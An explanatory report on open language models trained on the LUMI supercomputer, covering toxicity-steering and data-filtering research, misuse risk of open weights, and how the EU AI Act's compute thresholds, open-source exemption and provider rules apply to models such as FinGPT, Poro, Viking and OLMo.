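A concept can correspond to a direction in the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. In models trained on more toxic text, the direction for toxicity overlapped less with the directions for other concepts. These models wrote more toxic text at first, but steering them away from that direction as they wrote did less damage to their other abilities. On two standard toxicity tests, the models trained on toxic data then had the better balance between low toxicity and general ability.

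For this study, Li and colleagues had to vary the training data and train a new model each time, so they needed a published design they could train again, and weights alone would not have been enough. They did not use the OLMo model that Ai2 had trained on LUMI.

FinGPT's developers removed toxic passages from its training text. If the result also holds for Finnish, that filtering may have made the model harder to detoxify later.

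It also seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtering worked. O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain the difference. Toxicity is a tendency, which a model can show without precise knowledge and may need to recognise in order to avoid. Facts about pathogens are precise and come from a small part of the training text, so a model that never sees that text is unlikely to work them out. In support of this hypothesis, they found that models another team had trained on text filtered for toxicity did not consistently resist further harmful training better than unfiltered ones.

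*Deep Ignorance* depended on open data. The team filtered a public collection of web text and copied the design of Pythia, an earlier open model family from EleutherAI. With only finished weights, they could have tested safeguards added after training, but not the effect of leaving text out of the training data. The work did not use LUMI, although some of it ran on another academic machine, the Isambard cluster in Britain.

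### What misuse needs and what research needs

Seger and colleagues point out that the weights and a description of the model's design are enough to run it, and the remaining code is easy to write. Training data adds little for someone misusing a finished model. Both filtering experiments, however, required open data. A developer that publishes only weights therefore takes on most of the misuse risk and gives researchers only part of the benefit.

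Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of 16 notable open releases includes the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. OLMo gave researchers much more while posing a similar risk.

A checkpoint from late in training can do nearly everything the finished model can. A developer that considers its final model too dangerous to publish therefore cannot safely publish its late checkpoints either, even though researchers would learn a lot from them. Publishing training code and data also carries some risk, because it helps others build a similar model. The cost of computing still stops most people from building one similar to the largest models, but it does not stop governments or big technology companies.

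The developer of a dangerous model could publish some of the data and methods and let selected researchers study the weights under supervision. The experiments on toxic text and hazardous biology would still have been possible, since both teams trained their own small models. Whether their findings hold for much larger models is an open question. To test training-data filtering at the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, researchers would have to train a model that large from scratch, which would take far more computing time than any of the LUMI projects has received.

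## How the EU AI Act treats open models of this kind

The EU's AI Act applies the same rules to a model trained with free, publicly funded computing time on LUMI as to one trained in a company's own data centre. Which rules apply depends on how much computing went into the model, what it can do and the terms on which its developer released it.

The Act sorts general-purpose AI models into two tiers. The lower tier covers any model that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that others can build into their products. This definition has no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is only indicative, so a model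 trained with ten times as much computing falls outside the category if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold still falls inside it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The upper tier is for models with systemic risk, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for the lower tier. A developer can try to show that its model is not among the most advanced despite exceeding this threshold, and the Commission can also place a model trained with less compute in the upper tier.

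### What an open licence changes

A "provider" is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives every provider four main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation of the model and hand it to the authorities on request.
2. Give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems.
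3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting opt-outs by rights holders.
4. Publish a summary of the training content, using an official template.

Article 53(2) lifts the first two obligations for free and open-source models. Another article exempts their providers from appointing a representative in the EU, which helps an American institute such as Ai2. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission explains that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright.

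The provider of a model with systemic risk gets no exemption. It has all four duties and must also notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The exemption is based on the assumption that publishing a model makes some paperwork unnecessary. Safety tests are still needed after publication, so it is reasonable to end the exemption for these models. The duty to prevent theft means little for the weights once anyone can download them.

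The Commission's conditions for the exemption are stricter than the everyday meaning of "open source". The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. The provider can't charge for any of this, although it may sell optional services. It must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, including the model's capabilities and limitations.

Apache 2.0, the licence of Poro, Viking and OLMo, meets the licence condition. It mainly requires people who redistribute the model to keep the notices and mark their changes. The Llama licences almost certainly fail the condition, because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence from Meta, and the Commission lists this kind of user threshold as disqualifying. It makes no exception for thresholds that very few companies reach. Llama's list of forbidden uses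 is less of a problem, because the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions for safety.

The exemption for open models doesn't require developers to publish their training data, so Viking can get it even though its exact data mix is unpublished, just as OLMo can, whose developer published everything. Viking is more likely to fall short on the requirement to publish usage information, because LumiOpen never added the evaluation results it had promised.

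### Where the LUMI models fall

For ordinary large language models, the Commission accepts the same estimate that gave the earlier figures for Poro and Viking:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Repeated text counts each time the model processes it. FinGPT's eight passes through its Finnish text therefore count in full.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 |
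|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinGPT 13B | 13 billion | 300 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | About a quarter |
| OLMo 7B Twin, trained on LUMI | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | Just below |
| OLMo 7B, main release | 7 billion | 2.46 trillion | 1.03 × 10^23 | Just above |
| Poro 34B | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 2.0 × 10^23 | Twice |
| Viking 33B | 33 billion | 2 trillion | 4.0 × 10^23 | Four times |

FinGPT is probably outside the Act's category, and Poro and Viking are probably inside it. The two OLMo models fall on opposite sides of the compute threshold, although they performed almost identically when both had processed 2 trillion tokens. The Commission allows a 30% error in estimates of training compute, which is more than either model's distance from the threshold. A lawyer advising Ai2 would therefore do better to examine what OLMo can do than to dispute the exact compute figure.

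A model's parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much compute its training took. One of the Commission's examples is a model with only 600 million parameters that was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, over five times as much as that of the 13-billion-parameter FinGPT.

The Commission changed the compute threshold after a public consultation. Its earlier reference examples had included several models below 10^23 FLOP, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research. It dropped these models as "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope". This hints at what the Commission wants to regulate, but it does not exempt a non-profit whose model is above the threshold.

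### How much of LUMI the upper line would take

None of these models used anywhere near 10^25 FLOP in training. Poro trained at 174,378 tokens a second on 512 MI250X GPUs, so each GPU performed about 70 trillion useful operations a second, or 18% of its peak. At that rate, all 11,912 of LUMI's GPUs together would take about 140 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

This assumes that speed rises in proportion to the number of GPUs. In CSC's scaling test, each GPU kept 80% of its throughput at 3,072 GPUs, a quarter of the machine. If each GPU also kept 80% on the whole machine, the run would take about 175 days. Better software could shorten the run, since 18% leaves a lot of room to improve.

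In LUMI's unit of account, 10^25 FLOP is about 40 million GPU hours, more than thirteen times HPLT's 3 million. The smaller grants can be converted in the same way:

- **OpenEuroLLM's 1.5 million GPU hours** would yield about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly one Viking 33B.
- **One award of 140,000 GPU hours** from EuroHPC's 2024 AI call would yield about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the way to the lower line.

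These figures count an MI250X as one GPU, as EuroHPC does. If a project counted dies instead, its total would be half as large.

So LUMI's allocation system kept its users far below the systemic-risk tier, though no rule required this. LUMI-AI could change that. If its tenfold AI capacity means tenfold training speed, the whole machine would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 14 days, and a tenth of it would take 140 days. A grant that large would be unusual but conceivable. The Commission can raise the threshold, and the developer could argue that a model of this size is no longer among the most advanced. But the developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would reach the threshold, which could be before training starts.

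### Who is responsible when several partners build a model

OLMo's provider is Ai2, which developed the model and published it under its own name. If the Act applied to FinGPT, its provider would be the University of Turku.

The provider of Poro and Viking is harder to identify because a company and a university group published the models together as LumiOpen. When a consortium has a model built and releases it, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, but the consortium itself may be the provider. Silo AI, now part of AMD, seems the most likely provider because it presented the models to the public. However, the partners' agreement could indicate a different one, and the Commission says such cases need to be assessed individually.

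Under the Act's definition, CSC is not the provider of these models, because it neither had them developed for itself nor released them under its own name. However, none of the Commission's examples covers a centre that only supplies computing time. Helping users adapt their software doesn't make CSC a provider. It would become one if it commissioned a model through the LUMI AI Factory and published it as its own. The site that hosts the downloads isn't the provider either, because the Commission assigns that role to the developer who uploads the model.

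### What counts as research

The Act excludes models made and used solely for scientific research and development. It also does not cover researchers' work on a model before it is finished. But ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 25 No application to scientific research and development* shows that these exclusions do not remove the duty to comply once a system is on the market, even if a university calls its model research.

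Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, interprets the scientific exclusion as covering only models trained and deployed solely for research. On that reading, Poro would be unlikely to qualify, because a company helped to build it and its licence allows commercial use. OLMo has a stronger case because Ai2, a non-profit, built it to study language models, but its licence also allows commercial use.

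A developer could support its claim to a purely scientific purpose by limiting the model's licence to research, but the Commission lists research-only licences among those that fail the open-source test. If the research claim then failed, the developer would have all four duties instead of two. Apache 2.0 secures the open-source exemption but weakens the case for the research exemption.

A university could also argue that it hasn't placed its model on the market, because the Act requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include free supply. The Commission counts a first upload to a public repository as placing a model on the market, but it doesn't explain when a free upload by a university is commercial. Until the Commission or a court settles this, a university that publishes a model above 10^23 FLOP would be wise to write the copyright policy and the summary.

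Demonstrations are a separate risk for researchers. Adding a user interface to a model makes it an "AI system", which has its own rules, and *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that a demo on a website can count as one. A group that publishes weights and also hosts a small chatbot may therefore have to check two sets of rules.

### Building on someone else's model

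According to the European Commission, someone who further trains an existing model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, their duties as a provider cover only the modification.

BLUUMI has the same number of parameters as BLOOM, so the training compute for each can be compared by counting tokens. BLOOM's developers trained it on about 366 billion tokens, which puts the one-third threshold at 122 billion. The Turku group added roughly 40 billion, about a ninth of the original. The group would therefore not be the provider of a new model, regardless of how much the extra training improved the model's Finnish.

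Poro 2 is even further below the limit. Its developers trained the 70-billion-parameter version on 165 billion tokens, around 1% of the roughly 15 trillion Meta used for Llama 3.1. The unsuitable Llama licence therefore probably has no consequences for the Poro 2 team under the AI Act, because the team isn't a provider.

This result depends on Meta having disclosed its token count. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, and that model has no systemic risk, the European Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^23 FLOP. Poro 2's 7 × 10^22 would be about twice that. A company that keeps its training compute secret can create more legal work for people who build on its model.

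### Older models and the first year of enforcement

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then, including Poro, Viking and the first OLMo, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission will not require these providers to retrain a model or remove what it has learned if that is impossible or disproportionate. Providers must disclose and justify any such case.

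The training data summary should be easy to write for OLMo, because all its data is public. Viking's provider will have to describe the training data in more detail than it has so far. TildeOpen gets no extra time, since Tilde released it in September 2025. A model with 30 billion parameters crosses the 10^23 threshold after training on about 560 billion tokens, a small amount for its size.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require changes, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a university or a small company is €15 million. The Commission describes technical talks with providers of the most advanced models as its "first tool of choice", with its formal powers in reserve.

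*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Two days later, Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose companies that had published no training summary or had not answered informal questions. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security and risk.

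The Commission did not name the recipients, so the public does not know whether they include a developer of open models, though it would be surprising if they did not. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Irish research group AIAL, found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, although several others release open weights. In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but these were about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). There is no public evidence that any developer of a LUMI model received a request, and most of these developers have until 2027 to comply anyway.

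The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, left Article 53's four duties and its exemption unchanged as of 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes delays for high-risk AI systems and new bans on sexual content made without consent.

### Arguments over the exemption

People who want more openness can object that the exemption rewards developers for publishing weights while letting them withhold training data that some safety research needs. The training summary, which the Commission can cite in reply, is a weak substitute for the data. Open Future, which campaigns for open digital resources, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the official template asks for broad ranges instead of precise figures on the size and make-up of the data. AIAL graded 38 published summaries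 and mostly gave them a C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. A summary of that quality would not let anyone repeat the work on toxic text or hazardous biology.

Developers complain that even two duties are a burden for a small team with no legal department. Experience so far suggests that the training data summary, at least, is manageable. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that open-source providers such as Hugging Face had published detailed summaries while leading commercial firms lagged behind. A team that already documents its data has most of the material it needs. This holds even for FinGPT's library texts, which the group could describe but wasn't allowed to share. Legal uncertainty is the more serious burden, because a university can't easily tell whether it counts as a provider.

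Critics worried about misuse object instead that the Act doesn't require developers of open models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to test them for dangerous abilities before release. The Commission can move a smaller model into the upper tier, but it may learn of the danger only after people have downloaded the weights, when an order to withdraw the model would come too late. This gap matters little for models like Poro, but it will matter more if developers learn to produce dangerous abilities with less computing.

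The one-third rule has a similar weakness. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing, so someone who does this and republishes the model will normally stay far below the limit. The Commission treats the limit only as an indicator, however, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the safeguards from a very capable model could meet that test, but the Commission would first have to find the person responsible, who may be anonymous or outside the EU.

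Computing thresholds also require honest reporting. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, three civil-society groups and several researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute. Checking would be fairly easy for models trained on LUMI, since CSC and EuroHPC know how many GPU hours each project received. The Commission has no such independent record for private data centres.
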